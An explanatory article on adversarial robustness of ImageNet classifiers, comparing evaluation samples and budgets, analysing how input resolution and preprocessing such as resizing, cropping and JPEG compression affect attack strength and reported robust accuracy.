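Reznik and colleagues used a different random sample, the 1,000 validation photographs that the ARES library uses. The budget was again 4/255 and the attack AutoAttack. Their tables and RobustBench's list have 19 networks in common, including these:

| Network | Clean, RobustBench's 5,000 | Clean, ARES's 1,000 | Robust, RobustBench's 5,000 | Robust, ARES's 1,000 |
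|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (MIMIR) | 78.62% | 79.0% | 59.68% | 61.4% |
| Swin-L (ARES) | 78.92% | 79.7% | 59.56% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 77.00% | 78.1% | 57.70% | 60.5% |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz and others) | 79.36% | 79.6% | 53.82% | 55.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman and others) | 68.46% | 70.5% | 38.14% | 40.0% |

All 19 networks scored higher on the ARES sample, by an average of 1.0 points in clean accuracy and 1.6 points in robust accuracy. They were all tested on the same 1,000 photographs, so a slightly easy sample would raise all their scores together. Nineteen increases out of 19 would be much more surprising if each network had been tested on its own random photographs. An average difference of 1.6 points is about one standard error for two samples of these sizes. Differences in software could also contribute.

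The increase in robust accuracy ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 points, so subtracting 1.6 from every ARES score wouldn't make the two sets of results interchangeable. Mixing them can reverse a ranking. MIMIR's network scores higher than the ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem on either sample, but its 59.68% on RobustBench's sample is lower than the ConvNeXt-L's 60.5% on the ARES sample.

The order of the top two also changes. On the ARES sample, the ARES Swin-L leads MIMIR's network by nine photographs instead of trailing it by six. With 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the same 1,000 photographs, MIMIR's network leads again, 64.4% to 63.9%.

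### Smaller samples for expensive defences

Some defences are so slow that researchers test them on even fewer images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes DiffPure, which tries to remove an attack from an image before the classifier receives it. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the adversarial change, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. An attacker who knows the defence has to compute gradients through this whole process, so Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 random images. RobustBench wouldn't accept DiffPure because it has a random component.

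To make the comparison fair, Nie and colleagues also tested existing robust networks on the 512 images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the networks again scored higher than on RobustBench's sample.

| Existing network | RobustBench's 5,000 | DiffPure's 512 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman and others) | 34.96% | 37.89% |
| ResNet-50 (Robustness library) | 29.22% | 31.06% |
| ResNet-50 (*Fast is better than free*) | 26.24% | 26.95% |
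| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman and others) | 38.14% | 39.25% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure scored 40.93%. That is 3.0 points higher than Salman and others' ResNet-50 scored on the same photographs, and 6.0 points higher than that model's score on the RobustBench leaderboard. Using the leaderboard score for comparison would therefore double DiffPure's apparent advantage. The 3.0-point difference corresponds to only about 16 photographs, and DiffPure's own score varied by about 2 points from run to run.

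Nie and colleagues say that most existing networks' scores don't change much on the smaller sample. A shift of 2.9 points is within the expected error for 512 photographs, but it is nearly as large as the improvement they report on this architecture.

They also measured clean accuracy on a different set from robust accuracy, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the exact share of photographs that the attack broke. They say the clean accuracy comes from the whole test set, but their figures for the four existing networks match RobustBench's 5,000-photograph figures to the last digit.

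### The 2017 competition's images and a larger budget

Research on transfer attacks often uses the 1,000 images that organisers released for the NeurIPS 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The images are 299 by 299 pixels and labelled with ImageNet's classes. Papers that use them usually allow an L∞ budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's. The larger budget suits transfer attacks, which can't use the target network's gradient and often fail with small changes.

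A success rate from this set can't be converted into a RobustBench score, because the images, input resolution and budget all differ and the attacker usually knows less about the network. A network could resist many transferred attacks at 16/255 and still have a robust accuracy of zero at 4/255 when the attacker uses the network's gradients.

### Testing only photographs that the network gets right

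Many studies attack only images that the network already classifies correctly. Robust accuracy on these images is 100% minus the attack success rate, so MIMIR's Swin-L would score 75.9% instead of 59.68%.

This can change the ranking considerably. MixedNUTS, which has the highest clean accuracy of the 30 entries, would score 71.8% and drop from fourth to eleventh.

Studies that compare several networks often keep only the images that all of them classify correctly, as Ozbulak and colleagues did. The set then depends on the choice of networks, and a weak one such as AlexNet removes many images that the others classify correctly. The remaining images are probably easier than average and need a larger change to fool a network, so attacks may succeed less often than they would on all the images that each network classifies correctly.

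The subjects of the photographs also affect the results. If Ozbulak and colleagues had used only canine photographs, their attacks would have produced 40% more successful adversarial images per photograph than on the full set, and with only birds, 24% fewer. Random sampling keeps such groups roughly in proportion, but a researcher who picks a few convenient classes can shift the result by much more than the standard error.

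### How much clean accuracy robust networks lose

RobustBench reports clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 entries on four RobustBench lists, including the 30 on ImageNet-1K. For each network, he subtracted the published clean accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a closely related architecture.

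The ImageNet entries were 8.5 points less accurate on average. Among the ResNet-50s, the loss varies widely with the training method. PyTorch's ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.13%. The robust one from Salman and others scores 12.1 points lower, the Robustness library's 13.6 points lower, and the one from *Fast is better than free* 20.5 points lower, the largest loss on the list.

The average loss of 8.5 points is slightly too small, because the 30 entries appear to include the ordinary ResNet-50 at the bottom of RobustBench's list. Bunzel's mean clean accuracy of 73.12% matches the list only if that network is counted; without it, the mean is 73.01%. Bunzel also reports that one ImageNet entry beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points, which is exactly the difference between the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.52% on RobustBench's 5,000 photographs and the 76.13% that PyTorch reports. This entry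 was therefore almost certainly an undefended network compared with itself. Leaving it out raises the average loss to 8.8 points.

On average, the ImageNet entries are 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary network in Bunzel's data, which scores 91.0%, and 9.5 points less accurate than the median one. The comparison with the same architecture comes closest to measuring how much accuracy robust training loses, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the robust and ordinary networks often had different training schedules and data augmentation. For ResNet-50 and other networks in PyTorch's library, Bunzel used the weights from the original training recipe. Using weights from the library's improved recipe would make the loss look larger.

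In Bunzel's comparison, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, partly because researchers moved from ResNets to larger and more accurate architectures. AdvXL, which isn't in the comparison, reaches 83.9%. Measuring how much its robustness lowered its clean accuracy would require an ordinary ViT-g/14 trained on the same billion images.

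## Does a higher input resolution make a model easier to attack?

Larger inputs give an attacker more values to change. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 values and a 299 by 299 picture has 268,203, while a 32 by 32 picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. In theory the extra values should help the attacker, and ordinary networks do tend to become easier to fool as their inputs grow. But several robust ImageNet networks resist attacks slightly better at 256 or 288 pixels than at 224. The answer also depends on the norm, because under L2 the same ε allows less change per value, on average, in a larger picture, while under L∞ the limit per value stays the same.

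### How each norm grows with the picture

Suppose that someone enlarges a picture by copying every pixel into a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, and enlarges an attacker's change $\delta$ in the same way. The largest change to any one value stays the same. Every squared change now appears $b^2$ times, so the L2 norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{b^2} = b$, and the L1 norm grows by $b^2$. To allow the same change per value at the new size, the budgets therefore have to become

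$$\varepsilon_\infty' = \varepsilon_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon_2' = b\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad \varepsilon_1' = b^2\,\varepsilon_1 .$$

The table applies this to the usual ImageNet budgets.

| Side of the input | Values | Largest L2 norm of a change within L∞ 4/255 | L2 budget equivalent to 2.0 at 224 | L1 budget equivalent to 75 at 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| 224 | 150,528 | 6.1 | 2.00 | 75 |
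| 256 | 196,608 | 7.0 | 2.29 | 98 |
| 288 | 248,832 | 7.8 | 2.57 | 124 |
| 299 | 268,203 | 8.1 | 2.67 | 134 |
| 448 | 602,112 | 12.2 | 4.00 | 300 |

If the L2 budget stays at 2.0 instead, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each value by 1.3 grey levels at 224 pixels but only 0.66 at 448. With an L1 budget of 75, the change per value falls more sharply, and at 448 pixels it is a quarter of what it is at 224.

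*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) follows the L2 rule, scaling its training budgets with the side length of the image. The budgets are 0.25 and 0.5 for 32-pixel images, and 1.75 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet at 224 pixels, where the side is seven times as long.

### Why more values should help the attacker

In Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, an attack on $n$ values changes the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If $m$ stayed the same, doubling the number of values would double the change.

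Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this estimate, because the weights do not stay the same size. Before training, software sets a network's weights at random and makes them smaller for units with more inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A unit with $n$ inputs gets weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the effect of the attack grows as

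$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

Since $\sqrt{n}$ is proportional to the image's side length, the effect should be 1.33 times as large at 299 pixels as at 224, and seven times as large at 224 as at 32. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for a wide range of deep networks, and also for L2 and L1 attacks if their budgets grow with image size as in the table.

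The proof assumes random weights that average zero and are independent from layer to layer, which is true only before training. It doesn't cover the shortcut connections in a ResNet. Averaging neighbouring values inside the network also weakens the effect. The proof predicts how much the attack raises the loss, not how many answers it changes. Multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant changes the loss but leaves every predicted class unchanged.

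To test whether the prediction holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size, all with the same number of weights. Accuracy on unaltered pictures did not depend on the size, but the gradients grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

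Copied pixels contain no new information, so in this experiment only the attacker could gain from the larger size. Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolution, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into a 12-class set of about 80,000 pictures at 256 by 256 pixels and compared these pictures with shrunken copies. Vulnerability again grew with size, but adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the full-size pictures than on the shrunken ones.

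### A geometric argument about all classifiers

The argument from weights applies to networks as people build them, but Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. They treated a picture with $n$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. When $n$ is large, any region that fills at least half of the cube is close to nearly every point outside it. So if a classifier labels less than half of the cube "ostrich", almost every point with that label is close to a point with a different label.

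This becomes a statement about pictures only if the pictures of a class are well spread out. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that the pictures of class $c$ reach anywhere in the cube, where 1 means that they are spread perfectly evenly. A random picture of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least

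$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent follows *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original theorem.

With $U_c = 1$ and the usual budget of 2.0, no classifier could protect more than about three pictures in ten million. The formula doesn't include the number of values in a picture, so the same total L2 change is enough at any resolution, even though the change per value shrinks as the picture grows.

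However, pictures spread evenly over the cube would look like random noise, and even a tiny departure from evenness greatly weakens the guarantee. Suppose a class's pictures filled a box covering 99.99% of the range of each value. At 224 by 224, this box has a volume of $0.9999^{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0000003, so $U_c$ is about 3.4 million and the guaranteed probability falls to 4%. If the box covered 99.9% of each range, the formula would give a negative number, so there would be no guarantee. Real classes occupy far less of the cube than either box, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

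The theorem is weaker still for L∞ attacks. With $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the formula is negative even for perfectly even pictures.

Shafahi and colleagues also concluded that image size alone does not make models easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST's handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a $b$ by $b$ block, and proved that the L2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly $b$. The change per pixel value is therefore the same at every size. In their experiments, ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks withstood about twice the L2 change each time the image's side length doubled, as the theorem predicts.

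Shafahi and colleagues then compared images of digits enlarged to 56 by 56 (3,136 values each) with CIFAR-10's colour photographs (3,072 values each). Both sets have ten classes, yet networks were far easier to fool on the photographs. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

### Do real photographs fit the theory?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that the geometric argument attributes a fault of the networks to the data. Photographs become more concentrated in the cube as resolution rises, because neighbouring pixels become more alike, and the extra detail should make the classes easier to tell apart. In a related 2023 result, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all the pictures in at least one class lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. If the classes are also far enough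 apart, a robust classifier does exist.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the first condition by fitting a box around the images of each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the box's average side length fell from about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96 by 96. Images packed into such a small box have a high density, so Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee for any change of realistic size.

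The exact figures are doubtful. The researchers had only 300 photographs per seed class and added rotated, cropped and compressed copies to get enough images. At 96 by 96, they fitted a box in 27,648 dimensions to only slightly more images than that, which by itself makes some sides of the box very short. But the formula fails even at far lower concentration than they measured, so the general conclusion probably holds. Nobody has measured whether ImageNet's classes are far enough apart to meet the second condition.

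*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes that what matters is the number of directions in which a picture can vary while the network still assigns it to the same class, rather than the number of inputs. By the paper's measure, real pictures of an ImageNet-1K class vary in roughly 20 directions. The pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 assigns to the class vary in nearly 10,000 times as many, so an attacker has many directions to exploit that have nothing to do with what the class looks like. This could help explain why robust accuracy ranges from 0% to almost 60% among networks with the same 150,528 inputs, which input size alone cannot explain.

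### Robust networks tested at several sizes

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran the most direct ImageNet experiment in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained eight networks to resist L∞ attacks of 4/255 on 224 by 224 images, then tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384 without retraining. They scaled the resized image and the crop together, so each network saw the same part of the image at every resolution.

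All eight networks that Singh and colleagues tested were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. Moving from 224 pixels to the best size raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 points for a small vision transformer, the smallest gain, and by 2.2 points for two networks that process the image at a single scale, the largest. Singh and colleagues apparently chose each network's best size on the same images they used for the final score, so the smallest gains may be partly due to chance.

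They tested one network, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, with several L∞ budgets. The table gives its robust accuracy on RobustBench's 5,000 photographs.

| Budget | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
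| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, the network gained 1.2 points when the resolution rose from 224 to 256 pixels, and at 320 it still scored slightly higher than at 224. At 8/255, it lost 2.5 points when the resolution rose from 224 to 320.

Higher input resolution has two opposing effects on robustness. It raises clean accuracy, as it did for Touvron and colleagues' ResNet-50 at test time, so the model classifies more images correctly before any attack. But a 320-pixel image has about twice as many values as a 224-pixel one, and the attacker may change each of them by the full budget.

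The attack success rate, counted only over photographs that the network first classified correctly, separates vulnerability to the attack from clean accuracy. At 4/255 it changes little: 26.1% at 224 pixels, 25.5% at 256 and 26.7% at 320. More than half of the 1.2-point gain in accuracy under attack at 256 therefore comes from higher clean accuracy. At 8/255, the success rate rises from 59.9% at 224 to 63.9% at 320, which lowers accuracy under attack by 3.0 points, while higher clean accuracy raises it by only 0.5.

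This fits the $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ rule. A larger picture improves clean accuracy by the same amount whatever the budget ε, but it helps the attacker more as ε grows, so the best size should shrink. In the table, the best size is 288 pixels at 2/255 and 256 at 8/255.

Singh and colleagues found that networks with a convolutional stem lost less robustness at the highest input resolutions than networks whose first layer cuts the image into separate patches.

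### The same networks under L2 attacks

For L2 attacks, Singh and colleagues raised ε in proportion to the image's side length, because keeping it at 2.0 would clearly make the attack weaker per value on larger images. They concede that the scaled attack is arguably stronger than the original. At 224 pixels, an ε of 2.0 is enough to change four values from 0 to 1, while at 448 pixels the scaled ε of 4.0 is enough to change 16. Those 16 values cover the same share of the image as the original four, but the attacker can place them separately.

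With the scaled budget, the gains from higher resolution were marginal. Networks with a convolutional stem kept almost the same L2 robustness even at much larger image sizes. These results are less precise than the L∞ ones because Singh and colleagues used only 1,000 images and one attack instead of the full AutoAttack. None of the networks had been trained against L2 attacks.

### Networks trained at other sizes

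Testing a 224-pixel network on larger pictures takes it outside the conditions it was trained for. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports results for networks both trained and tested on larger pictures. With standard adversarial training, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.0% at 224 pixels to 36.9% at 380, contrary to the common belief that larger inputs weaken robustness. At 224 pixels, a wider network reached 36.7% and a deeper one reached 39.4%. The larger pictures have 2.9 times as many values and therefore require more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

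Standard attacks defeat ordinary ImageNet networks almost completely at any input resolution, so comparing these networks can't show whether higher resolution makes a model easier to attack. In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) tested a ResNet-18 at 56, 112 and 224 pixels. Its accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.1%, and they drew no conclusion about the effect of resolution.

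They did see a pattern when they compressed each attacked picture as a JPEG before classifying it. Larger pictures did better under small budgets, but at 8/255 and 16/255 the 224-pixel pictures did very badly. This resembles the reversal that Singh and colleagues found. However, the compression may simply have removed part of the attack, and an attacker who planned for compression could prevent that.

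### 192 networks at four resolutions

The largest study of resolution so far does not use ImageNet-1K. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so that the content stayed the same while the number of values changed. They used three data sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
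- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

For every data set and image size, they trained four kinds of network in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a program that removes noise. That makes 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single image size.

The researchers used projected gradient descent with very small steps and practically no limit on the total change, stopping as soon as the network gave a wrong answer. They recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all the values, and looked for the MSE at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures the network had first classified correctly.

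For the most robust network at each size, this MSE fell steadily as the images got larger. From 64 to 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB. Ordinary networks showed the same trend.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values, $n$, so the L2 norm is $\sqrt{n \times \mathrm{MSE}}$. The pattern is more complicated once the published figures are converted. For each data set, the first row is the typical change per value (the square root of the MSE), and the second is the L2 norm of the whole change.

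| Data set | Change needed for 90% success | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | grey levels per value | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | L2 norm | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | grey levels per value | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| | L2 norm | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | grey levels per value | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | L2 norm | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

On Food-30, the attacker needed less than half as much change per value at 400 pixels as at 64, but more than twice the total L2 norm. Larger pictures therefore look easier to attack if the MSE is fixed and harder if the L2 budget is fixed.

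The $\sqrt{n}$ rule predicts a constant L2 norm. The norm was fairly close to constant on ResynthDB but grew by a factor of 2.6 on Food-30. If resolution did not affect the perturbation per value, the norm on Food-30 would have grown by a factor of 6.25, as the side length of the picture did. Food-30 is the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four sizes, while on the other two data sets the most robust network changed with size.

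One kind of network uses CLIP's image encoder, which first resizes every picture to 224 by 224, so the network's input size is always the same. Without any defence, its MSE on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the picture size rose from 64 to 400 pixels. The network's input size can't explain this drop, but the attacker's freedom to make finer changes and the extra detail in the pictures may.

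### Choosing the wrong answer in a larger picture

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks. On VegSeed, these needed 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB, it fell at first but was higher at 400 pixels than at 64, where the changes are so small that the ratio is hard to measure reliably.

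They explain the general trend by extending Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. If the classifier assigns at least a share $V_0$ of the cube to every class, an attacker who wants a particular class needs an extra L2 distance of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}.$$

For 1,000 classes of equal volume, this is about 1.5 at any resolution, so the extra change per value shrinks as the picture grows. The theorem again assumes that the pictures of each class are spread widely through the cube. The researchers' own measurements contradict this, so the theorem can't predict how large a change a targeted attack needs on real photographs.

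### What the 2026 results mean for ImageNet

These results are good evidence that attacking larger images usually takes a smaller change to each pixel value, but the size of the effect may not carry over to ImageNet-1K. The data sets tested have 10 to 30 classes instead of 1,000, and far fewer training images. The effect was largest on ResynthDB, where the network has to rely on faint traces left by an image generator rather than on visible objects.

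MSE also differs from the usual L∞ budget because it measures the average size of the change and doesn't limit the change to any single value. The success rate excludes images the network misclassified before the attack, so it doesn't reflect the gain in clean accuracy that helped Singh and colleagues' networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that networks with larger inputs may still give more correct answers overall when the changes are very small.

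The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Singh and colleagues' network also became easier to attack at 320 pixels when the budget was large, but at 4/255 its higher clean accuracy made up for this.

### Which scores can be compared across resolutions?

Networks with different input sizes can be tested with the same L∞ budget ε, as they are on RobustBench. If the network with larger inputs scores higher, the difference can't be due to a weaker budget. A lower score may be partly due to the attack having more values to change, so the score alone doesn't show whether the network would also be weaker at the smaller input size.

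With an L2 budget, the same ε allows less change per value in a network with larger inputs, and that network may look more robust for this reason alone. To keep the change per value equal, the budget must grow in proportion to the image's side length, so a budget of 2.0 at 224 pixels becomes 2.57 at 288. A comparison at a fixed ε instead measures the total change that a network can withstand.

The L1 budget has to grow with the image's area, so leaving it fixed distorts the comparison even more than leaving the L2 budget fixed. AdvXL, the network with the highest published L∞ score, finished its training at 336 pixels. If it was also tested at that size, the usual L2 budget of 2.0 was equivalent to only 1.33 at 224 pixels, and the L1 budget of 75 to only 33. The smaller effective budgets could then explain part of its lead of 13 to 14 points over earlier networks on those two norms, but not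 its L∞ lead.

Researchers can avoid this question by using one input size for every network. Reznik and colleagues did this in their 2026 study for the four main classifiers, which all take 224 by 224 pixel images.

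## Do these results hold for an attacker who can only change the original photograph?

RobustBench's attacks change the cropped array of pixel values that the network takes as input. Someone attacking a photo website usually can't change that array directly. They can only upload a file, which the website's software then decodes, resizes and crops. If $x$ is the original photograph, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $t$ is this preprocessing and $f$ is the network, then an array-level attack produces the output $f(t(x)+\delta)$, while a file-level attack produces $f(t(x+\delta))$.

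If an attacker can only change the original photograph, the preprocessing also acts on that change. How much this hinders the attacker depends mostly on whether they take the preprocessing into account.

### What resizing and cropping do to a change

If a row has eight pixels, the software averages each pair to get four values and keeps the middle two. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels.

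| Change to the eight pixels | After averaging | After the crop |
|---|---|---|
| +4, −4, +4, −4, +4, −4, +4, −4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| +4, +4, 0, 0, 0, 0, −4, −4 | +4, 0, 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, +4, +4, −4, −4, 0, 0 | 0, +4, −4, 0 | +4, −4 |

The first change cancels out in the averages, and the second lies outside the crop. The third reaches the network at full strength because the attacker changed both pixels of each pair in the same direction.

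Bilinear resizing computes each value in the array as an ordinary weighted average of values in the file, and an average can't change by more than the largest change to the values in it. Changing the file by up to 4 grey levels therefore changes the array by at most 4, which an array-level attacker could have done directly. So for the same L∞ budget, a network's true robust accuracy can't be lower against a file-level attacker than against an array-level one.

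Accuracy under attack may be higher against this attacker, who can't produce every change to the resized array. When Pillow's bilinear method shrinks a picture, neighbouring values in the array share some of the original pixels, which limits how differently they can change. Suppose the attacker can change each original pixel by at most 4 and wants the values along a row of the array to change by +4 and −4 in turn. If the picture is shrunk a lot, those changes can reach only +2 and −2.

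Bicubic resizing breaks this rule because it gives some pixels negative weights. Halfway between two pixels, a common version gives the nearest four pixels weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Changing those pixels by −4, +4, +4 and −4 therefore changes the resized value by 5.

An L2 budget means something different for the file than for the array. The third change in the table has an L2 norm of 8 in the file but 5.7 in the array.

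### Attackers who ignore the preprocessing and attackers who use it

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how much preprocessing hinders an attacker who can submit pictures and see only the predicted class. Such an attacker usually starts from a picture the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original photograph, keeping it just on the wrong side of the border between the classes. To find a good direction, the attacker submits many slightly different pictures and notes which ones change the predicted class.

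Preprocessing makes many of these queries useless. For example, two pictures that differ only outside the crop become the same array, so they must get the same answer.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested the attacks on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing each attack 5,000 queries per photograph. They compared the average L2 norm of the final changes, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The table shows the results for untargeted HopSkipJump, the strongest of the three untargeted attacks they tried.

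| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An attacker who ignores bilinear shrinking needs a change about seven times as large as with no preprocessing, while one who accounts for it needs a change only 1.7 times as large. With JPEG compression, an attacker who accounts for the compression needs a smaller change than with no preprocessing, perhaps because compression alone moves some photographs closer to a wrong answer.

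Geometry explains much of the gap. Nearest-neighbour shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels keeps about one pixel in 21. If the attacker spreads a change evenly over the file, most of it falls on pixels that the software discards, so its L2 norm has to be 1,024/224, or 4.6, times as large as that of a change made after shrinking. The measured ratio is 4.5. For the crop, the same calculation gives 1.14 and the measured ratio is 1.17.

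The informed attack has two stages. The attacker first submits pictures that are already the right size, so that the preprocessing leaves them unchanged, and finds a small adversarial picture in the usual way. They then calculate the smallest change to the full-size photograph that the software will turn into that exact picture. For a crop, they put the original borders back, and for resizing, they solve a linear algebra problem that has an exact solution. In the example above, an attacker who needs +4 and −4 in the array would get the change shown in the last row of the table.

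This method can fail to help when the picture shrinks only a little. With bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, it needed a change with a norm of 6.1, compared with 5.1 for an attacker who ignored the resizing. The smallest change to the array doesn't always correspond to the smallest change to the file. A second method, which works on the full-size photograph but favours changes that survive preprocessing, reduced the norm to 3.4.

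More queries don't make up for ignoring the preprocessing. In a targeted attack on images shrunk by nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker who ignored the resizing made changes about 4.5 to 4.8 times as large as one who accounted for it, whether the attack used 500 queries or 50,000.

Knowing the preprocessing steps helped the attacker less when they were close to the usual ImageNet procedure. When the software shrank a photograph from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded the values to 8 bits, a targeted attack needed a perturbation with a norm of 122.4 if the attacker didn't know these steps and 97.9 if the attacker did, a reduction of 20%.

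Attackers can also discover the preprocessing by guessing and checking. They find two pictures that differ by one grey level in one pixel but that the system classifies differently. Then they alter both pictures in ways that wouldn't affect the classifications if their guess were right. If each picture keeps its original classification in repeated trials, the guess is probably correct. On ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, this took about 49 queries for common resizing settings and 632 on average when the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker has to do this only once per system.

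A related attack hides a different picture inside a large photograph, so that the hidden picture appears when software shrinks the photograph. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this works because resizers don't use all pixels equally. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found the attack easy to detect and defeat, but *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most defences fail once the attack also exploits the classifier's weaknesses.

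### Resizing and cropping as defences

In 2017, two groups proposed extra preprocessing to protect ImageNet classifiers. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, cut 30 random squares of 90 by 90 pixels from each picture, enlarged them to 224 by 224 and averaged the network's predictions. Against attackers who knew the ResNet-50's weights but not the defence, this method classified 40% to 60% of the pictures correctly, compared with the network's 76% on unaltered pictures.

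They also tried JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, and two methods that rebuild the picture, one from selected pixels and the other from small patches of other photographs. They concluded that a strong defence should be random and include steps that have no usable gradient. An attacker would then have to fool the network on every picture the defence might produce, without a gradient to follow.

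Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. They tested the defence on photographs that all their networks had originally classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a convolutional network, to 0%. Random resizing and placement raised accuracy on the same attacked pictures to 96.9%. The defence came second of 107 in the NeurIPS 2017 competition when combined with a network trained on adversarial examples.

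Even a very small change of size could undo an attack. Xie and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 at 330 pixels and then enlarged the attacked pictures to 331, with these results:

| Attack | Accuracy at 330 pixels | Accuracy at 331 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 2.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepFool | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| One gradient step, ε = 10/255 | 36.4% | 51.0% |

Both columns refer to the same network, so the extra pixel stopped the attack from transferring between two input sizes, not between two networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, so slight resizing or rounding can undo it. The one-step attack, which uses its whole budget, survived the resizing much more often.

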